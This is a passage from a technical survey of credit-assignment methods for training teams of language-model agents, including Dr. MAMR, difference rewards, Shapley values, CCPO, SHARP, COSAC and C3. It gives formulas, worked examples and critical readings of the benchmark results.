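A bias does arise if successes are short and failures are long. Suppose a message leads to success half the time, with a baseline of 0.5, and that successes take two turns and failures six. Its average contribution is

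$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.5}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.5}{6} \approx +0.08,$$

so training reinforces the message even though it is no better than average. If successes take six turns and failures two, the result is −0.08. The explanation therefore works if conversations with an idle solver tend to succeed quickly and fail slowly. This is plausible when the planner can solve easy problems alone, but the finding that such conversations are shorter doesn't establish it.

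### Rewarding influence and allowing a fresh start

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

- **No division by turns.** The trainer adds up the turns' contributions without dividing by $T$.
- **A reward for influence.** The trainer removes a message from the history and measures how much the probability of the next message changes. It averages this over messages with nearly the same meaning from other rollouts, which makes the estimate less dependent on wording and needs no extra rollouts.
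- **A way to restart.** The solver can write a special token to discard its earlier work and begin again from the planner's instructions. The trainer checks whether hiding that work makes the final answer more likely. The restart earns +1 if this favours a correct answer or disfavours a wrong one, and −1 in the opposite cases.

The advantage for each message is the usual advantage from the final result, plus 0.1 times each of the two new signals after rescaling. As printed, the influence formula subtracts the probabilities in the wrong order, so it would favour messages that make the next one less likely. This is probably a misprint.

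With Qwen2.5 models, Dr. MAMR averaged 58.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks at 7 billion parameters and 62.5% at 14 billion. At the same sizes, ReMA averaged 52.0% and 57.2%, and a single model trained with GRPO averaged 55.1% and 58.1%. With Dr. MAMR, the solver's influence grew during training, and the reward did not collapse.

Zhang and colleagues removed one change at a time to measure how much each contributes. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks on which they ran this test with the 7B model.

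| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single model, GRPO | 46.2 |
| ReMA | 41.0 |
| Dr. MAMR | 50.0 |
| Dr. MAMR with the division by turns | 45.0 |
| Dr. MAMR without the influence reward | 43.6 |
| Dr. MAMR without restarts | 47.2 |

Without the influence reward, the team did worse than a single model, even after the trainer stopped dividing the loss by the number of turns. The reward and the change to the loss both seem to matter, though two of the four benchmarks are small, with only 30 and 40 problems.

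The comparison with ReMA is less certain. Four of the seven scores listed for ReMA at 7 billion parameters match those Wan and colleagues reported for their single-turn version, in which the agents have separate weights and are updated in turn. Dr. MAMR also started from a model fine-tuned on restart examples prepared with GPT-4o, which may account for part of its lead.

An agent can also get a high influence score without contributing to the result. If a planner makes an arithmetic error and the solver builds on it, the planner's message scores high because it strongly influenced the solver's. Only the advantage from the final result penalizes the error, and both agents share that advantage. Measuring an agent's contribution requires estimating what the team would have earned without it, as SHARP and CCPO do.

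## SHARP and CCPO: credit from leaving an agent out

A trainer can measure what an agent contributes by removing it and seeing how much the team's reward falls. CCPO and SHARP, both from early 2026, do this for teams of language models. They build on three older measures, which differ in what they compare the agent with.

### Three measures of contribution

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the theory behind *difference rewards* around 2001. An agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have earned if that agent had taken a default action $c_i$ and the others had acted as before:

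$$D_i = R(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) - R(c_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

For a language model, the default can be an empty message. Suppose a solver alone scores 0.5, a planner alone scores 0, and the two together score 0.8. The planner's difference reward is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the solver's is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. These add up to 1.1, more than the team's score of 0.8, because both rewards include the 0.3 that requires both agents.

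COMA (Foerster and colleagues, 2018) replaces the default with an average over the agent's own possible actions, weighted by how likely it is to take them. If the team scores 0.8 with a helpful plan and 0.5 with a useless one, and the planner writes each half the time, the average score is 0.65. A helpful plan then gets +0.15 and a useless one −0.15. With an empty message as the default, the same plans get 0.3 and 0. The gap is 0.3 either way, but COMA's credit shows only whether a plan was better than the planner's usual ones, not whether the team needs a planner. *CAPO* (Deshmukh, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) traces COMA's comparison to Wolpert and Tumer, who called it the *aristocrat utility*.

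The *Shapley value* was introduced in cooperative game theory in 1953. If the agents join the team one at a time, each is credited with the change in the team's score when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible joining order.

| Order of joining | Planner's increase | Solver's increase |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, then solver | 0 | 0.8 |
| Solver, then planner | 0.3 | 0.5 |
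| **Average** | **0.15** | **0.65** |

The two values add up to 0.8, exactly what the team earned. For $n$ agents, let $v(S)$ be the score of a team made up only of the agents in $S$, and let $B_\sigma$ be the set of agents that join before agent $i$ in the order $\sigma$. There are $n!$ orders, so agent $i$'s value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\Big(v(B_\sigma \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\sigma)\Big).$$

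Different orders of adding agents often form the same teams, so the amount of computation depends on the number of different teams. Each of the $n$ agents can be in the team or out of it, which gives $2^n$ teams to evaluate. Ten agents give 1,024 teams, and twenty give more than a million. Difference rewards require evaluating only the full team and, for each agent, the team without that agent.

Evaluating a team of language models with some agents removed requires care because later messages respond to earlier ones. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes replaying the original conversation up to the first message from a removed agent. From there, the remaining agents write new messages, and the removed ones contribute only a default. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments.

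### Whether the team's optimum survives

Difference rewards keep each agent's interests aligned with the team's. The subtracted term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s own action, so if agent $i$ alone switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$, the term cancels:

$$D_i(a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) = R(a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}) - R(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

The same holds for COMA. At the team's best joint policy, no agent can raise the team's reward by changing alone, so none can raise its own reward either, and the optimum remains an equilibrium. Every poor equilibrium also remains one. In the climbing game, when a pair is getting a reward of 7, either agent still lowers its reward if it alone switches to A.

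Shapley values don't have this guarantee, because they also credit an agent for what it could do in smaller teams. Suppose the planner starts writing draft answers instead of plans. It now scores 0.4 alone, but the drafts mislead the solver, and the pair's score drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The planner's Shapley value rises from 0.15 to (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25, so training on it would reward a change that hurts the team. Its difference reward falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Difference rewards are therefore safer to train on, though Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide a payment after the work is done.

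The two measures also differ when agents are substitutes. If two solvers can each solve every problem alone, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so both get a difference reward of 0. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each, because each solver joins first in half the orderings and raises the score from 0 to 1 when it does. Yang and colleagues write that an agent duplicating another's work gets almost no Shapley credit, but in this case it gets half the reward.

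Zero is a poor description of what the two solvers contribute, and a designer who removed every agent with zero credit would remove both. But it is accurate as a training signal. If each solver independently succeeds 90% of the time and one success is enough, improving one solver by 10 percentage points raises the team's success rate by only 1 point, because the other solver usually succeeds anyway. The drawback is that training does little to keep either solver good. One can deteriorate with almost no effect on the team's success rate, which leaves the team dependent on the other.

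### CCPO: a chain and a vote

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, apply leave-one-out credit to two kinds of team. Their method is CCPO. In the first team, a thinker writes out its reasoning, and a solver reads it and gives the answer. The trainer samples four such rollouts per problem. It also has the solver answer the problem four times without the thinker's text. The thinker's credit in each rollout is

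$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}},$$

which is +1 if only the joint answer is right, −1 if only the solo answer is right, and 0 otherwise.

CCPO normalizes this credit twice. The trainer keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the thinker's credit across problems, and turns each credit $\Delta$ into $r = \tanh\big((\Delta - \mu)/\sigma\big)$, which lies between −1 and 1. It then compares the four values of $r$ for the same problem with one another, as GRPO does with rewards.

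The solver needs a different rule because removing the solver leaves no answer, so its difference reward would just be the team's reward. CCPO instead gives the solver a weighted average of its normalized scores with and without the thinker's text. The weight on the score with the thinker's text is 0.5 if the thinker has made no difference on average, and rises towards 1 as the thinker's record improves. This is meant to let the solver rely on a useful thinker without losing the ability to work alone.

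In the chain, the solver's chance of succeeding alone is the same whatever the thinker writes, so GRPO would cancel it anyway when comparing rollouts of the same problem. Luck in the individual solo attempts doesn't cancel. If the pair succeeds 80% of the time and the solver alone 50%, subtracting a solo result raises the variance of the thinker's reward from 0.16 to 0.41. The running statistics change how much weight each problem gets, but on average the update still favours the same messages as a shared reward would. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result can reduce noise, but they compare it with a shared reward that has no baseline, whereas GRPO already has one.

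The second team has three agents that answer independently and vote. To remove an agent, the trainer deletes its answer and recounts the votes, without generating new text. The result without that agent now depends on how its partners happened to answer in that rollout, so subtracting it can remove some of the random variation their answers add to the agent's credit. The table shows the credit, assuming all wrong answers agree and a tie counts as wrong.

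| Agents that are right | Team's answer | Credit for a right agent | Credit for a wrong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | right | 0 | – |
| 2 | right | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | wrong | – | 0 |

An agent earns credit only when its vote decides the result. When all three agents are right, none gets credit, because any two of them would have been enough. Whether this makes training less noisy depends on how often the agents are right. If each is right half the time, switching from a shared reward to this credit lowers the variance of an agent's reward from 0.25 to 0.19. If each is right 90% of the time, the switch raises the variance from 0.03 to 0.14.

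Li and colleagues also describe a version that divides the team's advantage among the agents with positive credit. When the team fails, no agent can have positive credit, so this version learns only from successes.

### CCPO's results

The voting experiment is the cleaner test, because it compares the same team under two rewards. Three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B answered LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. One model alone scored 31.6%, and the untrained team scored 37.0%. Training raised the team's score to 43.5% with a shared reward and 45.0% with counterfactual credit. The test set has 651 questions, so the gap between the two rewards is ten questions. At these accuracies, leaving an agent out should reduce noise.

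The main baseline for the chain is ReMA. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 first, then the average over six mathematics benchmarks, with blank entries counted as zero.

| Model | Single agent, GRPO | Untrained pair | ReMA | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 56.8 / 22.8 | 51.6 / 23.2 | 60.0 / 24.0 | 61.0 / 25.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.0 / 32.1 | 46.4 / 19.3 | 78.0 / 39.9 | 79.4 / 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2 / 39.0 | 74.4 / 39.3 | 75.4 / 40.9 | 77.6 / 38.6 |
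| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 / 14.1 | 46.2 / 22.1 | 51.8 / 24.2 | 53.4 / 25.8 |

CCPO beats ReMA on MATH500 with all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On the six-benchmark average, it is ahead with two models and behind with the other two. Three of the six benchmarks are contests with few problems, so a few answers can determine which method has the higher average. With the 7B model, CCPO's average is also slightly below those of the untrained pair and the single agent.

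Li and colleagues then replaced the trained thinker's text with an empty message to see whether the solver used it. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0% to 56.4% with the 1.5B model, from 77.6% to 76.0% with the 7B model, and from 53.4% to 52.0% with Llama. The thinkers therefore help, but with the two larger models most of the pair's ability is in the solver.

### SHARP: masking a worker

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduced SHARP for teams in which a planner delegates subtasks to workers that search the web or run Python. One model plays every role. Each worker's reward has three parts:

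$$\bar{R}_m = 0.9\,R_{\text{team}} + 0.9\,R_{\text{marginal}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

- **The team reward** is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.
- **The marginal reward** is the team reward minus the reward when the worker's output is masked.
- **The tool reward** is the average validity of the worker's tool calls.

The marginal part is based on the Shapley value, but it compares only the full team with the team missing one worker. In the planner and solver example, this comparison would give credits of 0.3 and 0.8 rather than 0.15 and 0.65. SHARP's credits therefore need not add up to the team's reward. This matters little for training, since exact Shapley values can reward changes that hurt the team.

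If all of a worker's tool calls are valid, its reward is as follows.

| Answer with the worker | Answer without the worker | Worker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 1.9 |
| right | right | 1.0 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.1 |
| wrong | right | −0.8 |

A redundant worker on a successful team still earns a reward of 1.0, so SHARP reduces the reward for free-riding without removing it. The trainer then normalizes each agent's rewards separately, much as Dr. MAS does.

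In one example, the question is what percentage of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most of modern Jewry. A worker searched the web and found the correct figure, 92%. With the worker's report masked, the planner relied on memory and answered 85%, so the worker gets positive credit. In a second example, SHARP counts a worker as harmful. The question is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker accurately reported that no formal parties existed then, and the team answered accordingly. Without the report, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which is the benchmark's reference answer. The worker loses credit for correcting a faulty question, because any mistake in the reward carries over into counterfactual credit.

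### Where SHARP's credit can go wrong

Masking one worker leaves the other workers' messages in place, including any that relied on the masked worker's output. In the earlier search for Mark Dismore's birthplace, suppose one worker finds the town and a second uses the town to find the county. Masking the first worker leaves the second worker's report intact, so the planner can still answer. The first worker gets no marginal credit, even though the search would have failed without it. The section on C3 describes a measurement of the bias from leaving an agent out.

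Chance also affects the credit, because the planner writes a new answer after the masking. If a worker makes no difference and the planner succeeds half the time, the worker gets +1 in a quarter of comparisons and −1 in another quarter. Zhang's credit survey recommends repeating comparisons in which nothing has changed, to measure how much apparent credit is noise.

SHARP gives the planner the team reward plus $\lambda$ times the average of its workers' positive credits. Averaging discourages the planner from calling workers that add nothing. But this is not a difference reward, because the planner's own behaviour affects how well the team does when a worker is missing, so the proof that difference rewards preserve the team's optimum doesn't apply. With $\lambda = 1$, a planner that succeeds 60% of the time and always needs its one worker averages 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08, while a planner that always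 succeeds by itself averages 0.9. In principle, a planner could learn to depend on its workers when it doesn't have to. There is no sign of this in the experiments, where SHARP's marginal credit cut the trained teams' token use from about 9,100 to 8,300 per question.

### SHARP's results

SHARP trains its planner and workers on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, which require connecting several facts, and tests them on 200 other MuSiQue questions and three benchmarks not used in training. The table shows accuracy with Qwen3-8B. MATPO trains the same kind of planner and workers with a shared reward.

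| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GRPO | 45.9 | 28.0 | 7.5 | 30.2 | 27.9 |
| Planner and workers, untrained | 38.2 | 27.5 | 7.4 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
| MATPO | 47.0 | 31.7 | 7.5 | 37.1 | 30.8 |
| SHARP | 50.8 | 33.7 | 8.5 | 37.3 | 32.6 |

SHARP has the highest score on every benchmark and beats MATPO by 1.75 points on average. The abstract of *Who Deserves the Reward?* reports larger gains of 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over multi-agent systems. These gains are relative to the mean score of several baselines, some of them untrained. On MuSiQue, SHARP's lead over MATPO grows with model size, from 0.8 points at 0.6B parameters to 3.8 at 8B. With Llama 3.1 8B, SHARP averages 25.7%, compared with 22.7% for AceSearcher, a trained system that uses a shared reward.

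The SHARP paper also tests the method with parts of the marginal credit removed. On MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.0% with no marginal credit, 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% with credit for the workers only, and 50.8% with both. The paper concludes that the two kinds of credit reinforce each other. That may be right, but on 200 questions the two smaller gains amount to one or two questions each. The paper doesn't test SHARP without the tool reward.

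Marginal credit roughly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch, because the planner has to answer again for each masked worker. The share of worker calls with positive credit rose from 11.0% in the untrained system to 13.0% after SHARP training, and the share with negative credit fell from 5.5% to 4.4%. More than 80% of calls still had no measurable effect on the answer. The researchers suspect that many of these are redundant. Some may be substitutes for one another, and others may be sound work on questions that the team got wrong for other reasons.

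### COSAC: estimating credit from rewards already collected

Deshmukh and colleagues avoid scoring any extra rollouts. Their method, first called CAPO and later COSAC, looks for patterns in the rewards the team has already received. It assumes that the expected reward is a sum of separate contributions, one for each agent's action:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1, \dots, a_n] \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \varphi_k(a_k)$$

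A single linear regression estimates all the contributions. Suppose the planner and the solver either do their jobs or send an empty message, and the training data contains all four combinations equally often. An ordinary regression assigns 0.15 to the planner's work and 0.65 to the solver's. With two agents and evenly spread data, these match the Shapley values. But the planner's work is worth 0.3 when the solver does its job and nothing when it doesn't, and a sum of separate terms can't represent that dependence.

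In a more extreme case, two agents each choose a number and earn +1 if both numbers are even or both are odd, and −1 otherwise. If they choose at random, every number earns 0 on average, so the regression gives neither choice any credit. Deshmukh and colleagues tested a version of this game in which the second agent can see the first one's choice. Adding a term for every pair of choices raised the share of reward variation that the regression explained from 18% to 64%. It also made learning faster than MAGRPO's, where before it had been slower. But the number of terms grows quickly if larger groups of agents interact.

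In a chain, an early message also affects the reward by changing what later agents write. COSAC estimates this effect by sampling new continuations from the models and predicting their rewards with the regression, which requires more generated text but no more test runs. With four agents and four continuations per message, the later agents write 24 extra messages for every four-message rollout. The method is therefore well suited to tasks where scoring is expensive, such as those graded by people, but poorly suited to tasks where generating text takes most of the time.

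On a synthetic task where the correct credit is known, COSAC did better relative to MAGRPO as the team grew. With two agents, COSAC fell short of the best possible reward by 0.125 and MAGRPO by 0.116. With ten agents, COSAC fell short by 0.102 and MAGRPO by 0.125.

Two messages from language models are almost never identical, so a regression on exact messages would have nothing to compare. For multiple-choice science questions, COSAC groups messages by the answer they select. For programs, it groups similar messages using a small text-embedding model, and the regression also includes terms for pairs of groups.

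The programming experiment used four Qwen3-1.7B agents (a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer) on ten tasks, with three runs each. Averaged over training, the agents passed 94.8% of tests with COSAC and 86.7% with MAGRPO. One task accounted for 81% of the difference, and in 22 of the 30 runs both methods ended with the same reward. COSAC ran at four times its default learning rate to compensate for its smaller advantages, which may partly explain why it learned faster. Both methods were trained and scored on the same ten tasks, so the experiment measures how fast the teams learned those tasks but doesn't test whether better credit assignment produces better programs on new ones.

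## C3: credit from re-running the conversation with a different message

C3, the method introduced in *Exact Is Easier* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, March 2026, since revised), compares an agent's message with others that the same agent could have written at the same moment. Leaving the agent out, by contrast, compares its message with no message at all. C3 works because everything an agent reads in many teams is text. If the system keeps a full record, a trainer can go back to any message, replace it and let the team finish the task from there. Zhang's survey of team training lists C3 as the only method in its collection that measures counterfactual credit for single messages.

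### Restarting a run at one message

In the main experiments, a reasoner writes a short plan for a problem, and an actor reads the plan and writes the solution. At each decision point, the trainer does the following:

1. It freezes the policies and restores the text that the agent had read.
2. It samples $n$ alternative messages from that context.
3. It adds each message to the record and lets the remaining agents finish the task, once or several times.
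4. It averages the returns for each message and subtracts the average for the other messages.

If $\hat{Q}_j$ is the average return for message $j$, and every message gets the same number of runs, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j} \hat{Q}_k.$$

All the tokens in the message get this advantage, and the policy learns from it with PPO's clipped update. The method needs no critic. Its baseline is almost the same as MAGRPO's group average, since leaving out the message's own return only rescales the advantage. C3 differs from MAGRPO mainly in that it compares only messages that follow the same context.

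For each training problem, the trainer scores eight solutions, four for each of two plans. Suppose three of the solutions for plan A are right, but only one for plan B is.

| | Average return | Plan's advantage | Advantage of a right solution | Advantage of a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 0.75 | +0.50 | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| **Plan B** | 0.25 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −0.33 |

If one average were used for all eight runs, both messages in a successful run would get +0.5 and both in a failed run −0.5. Plan B would therefore get +0.5 in the run where the actor succeeded despite it. C3 instead gives plan B −0.5 and the successful solution to it +1. The wrong solution to plan A gets the largest penalty because the actor had a good plan and still failed.

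These eight solutions form a small version of the rollout tree described in the section on CoLLM. The MAGRPO baseline in Chen and colleagues' experiments instead runs the team eight times from the start, with eight different plans. Comparing it with C3 therefore mostly tests whether it helps to compare messages in the same context.

### When the credit is unbiased

C3's estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true advantage, $Q(h,a) - V(h)$. Here $Q(h,a)$ is the expected return after message $a$ in context $h$, and $V(h)$ is the expected return before the agent chooses a message. The average return of a message's runs has mean $Q(h,a)$. The other messages are independent samples from the agent's policy, so their average return has mean $V(h)$.

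The proof requires the trainer to fix the number of runs per message before seeing any results. Suppose a message succeeds half the time, and the trainer runs it up to twice but stops after a success. The recorded average is 1 with probability 0.5, 0.5 with probability 0.25, and 0 with probability 0.25. Its mean is 0.625, which is higher than the message's true success rate of 0.5.

The restored text must also include everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues ensure this by using a fixed rule to build each agent's input from the problem and the earlier messages. They turn off tools and run tests only on the final solution. An agent that keeps private notes outside the record would restart without them, and the trainer would have to undo any file changes made by later messages. A tool with random results is less of a problem, because it adds noise but no bias if the trainer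 can run it again from the same starting state.

The trainer has to restore the environment and can't just reuse the recorded results of later steps. *The Replay Gap* (2026) switched an agent to a different model partway through a task. After an early switch, the next action differed from the original about three quarters of the time, compared with 6% to 35% in control runs without a switch. An evaluator using the old record would have judged 92% to 97% of later decisions in situations that never occurred.

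Even an unbiased estimate of a message's value holds only for the current partners, so C3 measures credit again with new runs after each update. The agents can still overshoot when they all learn at once.

### How much noise remains

Suppose the trainer spends $B$ rollouts at one decision point and divides them equally between $n$ messages. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the return once the message is fixed, and assume it is the same for every message. Each message gets $B/n$ rollouts, so its average return has variance $s^2 n/B$. The average for the other $n-1$ messages has variance $s^2 n/(B(n-1))$. The two averages come from separate runs, so their variances add:

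$$\text{Var} = \frac{s^2 n}{B} + \frac{s^2 n}{B(n-1)} = \frac{s^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}$$

With four messages and 16 rollouts, the variance of a message's advantage is $s^2/3$. If a message leads to success half the time, $s^2$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation of its advantage is about 0.29. A message that raises the success rate by 10 percentage points can therefore easily look worse than average, so training has to average over many problems.

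For 16 rollouts, the noise depends on the number of messages as follows.

| Messages | Rollouts per message | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 $s^2$ |
| 4 | 4 | 0.33 $s^2$ |
| 8 | 2 | 0.57 $s^2$ |
| 16 | 1 | 1.07 $s^2$ |

Comparing two messages gives the least noise, but leaves the agent only one alternative to learn from. If the trainer divides a fixed number of rollouts evenly among $K$ decision points, the noise variance at each is $K$ times as large as it would be with a single decision point.

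The formula covers only the randomness in what happens after the message. For the last agent, $s^2$ is zero because a finished solution always gets the same score. One scored run per solution is therefore enough, and only earlier messages need repeated runs. The trainer's random sampling of alternatives is a separate source of noise that affects every agent.

### Checking credit against new runs

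Restarting a run also lets researchers check other ways of assigning credit. Chen and colleagues took decision points from the two-agent team and sampled four messages at each, keeping the policy fixed. As a reference, they continued the conversation to the end 16 more times from each message. They measured how closely each estimate's ranking of the four messages matched the reference ranking, using *Spearman's rank correlation*. This is 1 if the orders match, 0.8 if two neighbouring messages are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed.

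| Estimate | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Trained critic | 0.29 |
| C3 with 4 runs per message | 0.69 |
| A second set of 16 runs per message | 0.73 |

The last row shows roughly the best score to expect, since even a second set of 16 runs doesn't reproduce the reference exactly. C3 comes close to that score with a quarter as many runs. The first two rows cover 79 decision points and the last covers 88, because a point drops out when an estimate gives all four messages the same value. On the 75 points where every comparison was possible, C3 scored 0.70 and the second set of 16 runs scored 0.76.

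This is the most direct evidence about credit quality for any method covered so far. The other experiments mostly measure it indirectly, through the team's final accuracy, which also depends on the prompts, the models and the stability of training.

The critic in the audit is a small text encoder that predicts the return from the context and one message. It was trained on 400 decision points with 16 runs each. Even with up to four times as much training data, the upper end of the critic's 95% interval never exceeded 0.45, while the lower end of C3's was 0.59. But C3 had 16 runs at every point where the two were compared, whereas the critic needed none at those points. A critic as large as the policy might do better, so the result may not apply to the critics in CoLLM.

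Those critics are also used differently. A critic that predicts the return from the context alone gives the same prediction for every message at a decision point, so subtracting it can't change the order of the messages. CoLLM's update adds the critic's prediction for the following turn, which depends on the message. Chen and colleagues compare C3 with MAPPO, a version of PPO with a centralized critic, but not with CoLLM's update. In the settings they list, MAPPO subtracts the critic's prediction from the final return and doesn't use predictions for later turns.

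Ranking messages at one decision point is easier than identifying which turn mattered most. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) tested the harder task with a single 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At each of 172 turns, it compared the action the model had taken with the average of four alternatives, using 16 runs per action. It then repeated all the runs and checked whether the two sets of results agreed.

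The effect sizes agreed fairly well, with an ordinary correlation of 0.74, but the rankings of the turns agreed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.33. A few large effects can produce a high ordinary correlation even if the many turns with small effects are ordered differently each time. Only three of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero. The median rank correlation among turns from the same run was higher, at 0.60, but Zhang could calculate it for only 29 of the 43 runs.

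In a second test on 30 failed runs, going back to one turn and choosing the most successful alternative raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the original action. Choosing the turn by credit score was 3.3 points better than choosing it at random, but the uncertainty range for that difference ran from 2.1 points worse to 13.3 points better. Re-running can therefore find a better action at a given turn more reliably than it can identify the turn that caused a failure.

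### What deleting an agent does to the credit

Chen and colleagues criticize methods that measure an agent's credit by removing it. One such method is CCPO, in which Li and colleagues subtract the result without the agent from the result with all agents. Chen and colleagues argue that removal biases the credit because later agents then read something they would not normally see, but their mathematics supports a narrower conclusion.

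Suppose the trainer deletes message $a$ and lets all the later agents write again. The credit from deletion is $Q(h,a) - Q(h,\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is an empty message. The true advantage is $Q(h,a) - V(h)$. The difference between them is

$$\big[Q(h,a) - Q(h,\varnothing)\big] - \big[Q(h,a) - V(h)\big] = V(h) - Q(h,\varnothing).$$

The message $a$ cancels, so deletion shifts the credit of every message at that decision point by the same amount. For example, suppose four equally likely messages have expected returns of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the team scores 0.1 without any message.

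| Expected return | True advantage | Credit from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |

The shift works like a different baseline, so it doesn't change how credit ranks the messages or the average policy gradient. It disappears if the trainer subtracts the average credit of messages from the same context. More runs can't remove the shift, as Chen and colleagues point out, but an agent trained on this credit still learns to prefer the right messages.

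The shift does matter when a method uses the sign of the credit or compares credit between agents. In the example, even the worst message gets positive credit, so a method that divides a reward among the agents with positive credit would reward this agent for a message worse than its usual ones. The shift also differs between decision points, so if a planner's credit is 0.3 and a solver's is 0.2, we can't tell which did better relative to its usual work. A large shift can also make updates noisier, like any poorly chosen baseline.

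The proof requires every later agent to write again. When SHARP masks a worker, it keeps the other workers' reports, so the score without that worker can still depend on that worker's message. The shift can then differ between messages and change their ranking.

To measure the shift, Chen and colleagues deleted the opening message in a three-agent team on 150 MATH500 problems. They focused on 52 problems where the later agents' answers depended strongly on this message and the sampled alternatives led to different average returns. On these problems, the shift averaged about 0.20 in absolute value, but it was positive on some and negative on others, so the mean was only +0.02 and the team did almost as well overall without the message. Replacing the message with a neutral placeholder instead of deleting it made no detectable difference.

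In theory, the shift can be larger when later agents depend more on the deleted message, but the measurements don't show this pattern. The average size of the shift was 0.17 in the half of the sample with weaker dependence, and the published figures imply about 0.14 for the other half. Part of the measured size is probably sampling noise, since each estimate comes from a small number of runs.

### Why the signal disappears in long chains

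Chen and colleagues also tested whether C3 can measure the credit of the opening message in longer chains. They sampled four opening messages, ran each to the end four times, split the runs in half and ranked the messages separately with each half. The rank correlation between the two halves, called the *repeat reliability* of the credit, was 0.64 in a two-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain, so in the long chain the ranking from one half barely predicted the ranking from the other.

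The longer chains had at least as many runs per message as the shorter ones, so the drop can't be due to fewer runs. It happens mainly because the choice of opening message has very little effect on the final result, and random variation in the nine later messages obscures that small effect.

As a rough guide, reliability with $m$ runs per message is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2/m},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the messages' true values. Under this formula, raising reliability from 0.01 to 0.64 takes about 176 times as many runs, or about 350 per message in each half instead of two. The true number could be much larger, because a measured value of 0.01 is hard to distinguish from zero.

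Low reliability isn't necessarily a fault in the method. The reader that starts the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, and several restatements may be equally good. Later roles criticize, revise and check the solution, so they can repair a weak start. If the opening message doesn't affect the result, its correct credit is close to zero.

However, the change of opening role can't explain everything, because reliability with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 0.71 in a two-agent chain to 0.26 in a three-agent chain, even though both start with the same reasoner role. Reliability also excludes decision points where either half gives every message the same score. When the chains had equal total budgets, such points made up 35% of the total with two agents and 50% with three.

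Long chains also take a lot of compute, because all the later agents must write again for each alternative to an early message. With four alternatives per decision point and four runs per alternative, measuring credit throughout a chain of $K$ agents takes $4K + 8K(K-1)$ messages, not counting the original run. The last agent needs no repeated runs.

| Agents | Messages written |
|---|---|
| 2 | 24 |
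| 3 | 60 |
| 5 | 180 |
| 10 | 760 |

The number of messages grows with the square of the chain's length, far more slowly than in a full rollout tree. But in the ten-agent chain, 148 of the 760 messages would go to estimating the opening message's credit, which was almost pure noise.

### Training with C3

The main training experiments used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and limited each message to 512 tokens. All the methods scored eight solutions per problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five training runs.

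| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, PPO | 48.1 | 1.3 | 92.6 | 91.1 |
| Two agents, MAPPO | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| Two agents, MAGRPO | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| Two agents, C3 | 82.8 | 7.9 | 96.3 | 93.6 |

C3 solves about 41 more of the 500 MATH500 problems than MAGRPO, with a 95% interval of 7.5 to 9.1 percentage points. On the other three benchmarks, the differences between the two methods are too small to distinguish from chance. The starting model already scored above 90% on CMATH and GSM8K, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. The evidence that C3 trains models better than MAGRPO therefore comes almost entirely from MATH500.

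C3 also used fewer tokens than MAGRPO, 418 million compared with 703 million. For each problem, C3 generates two plans and eight solutions, while MAGRPO generates eight of each. Training took 77 hours with C3 and 87 with MAGRPO.

An earlier version of the paper tested other ways to arrange the eight solutions. Four plans with two solutions each gave 77.2% on MATH500, and one plan with eight solutions gave 77.4%. With one plan, the reasoner has no alternative plan to compare it with, but the team still did better than with MAGRPO. Some of C3's advantage seems to come from comparing solutions to the same plan, rather than from giving the reasoner better credit.

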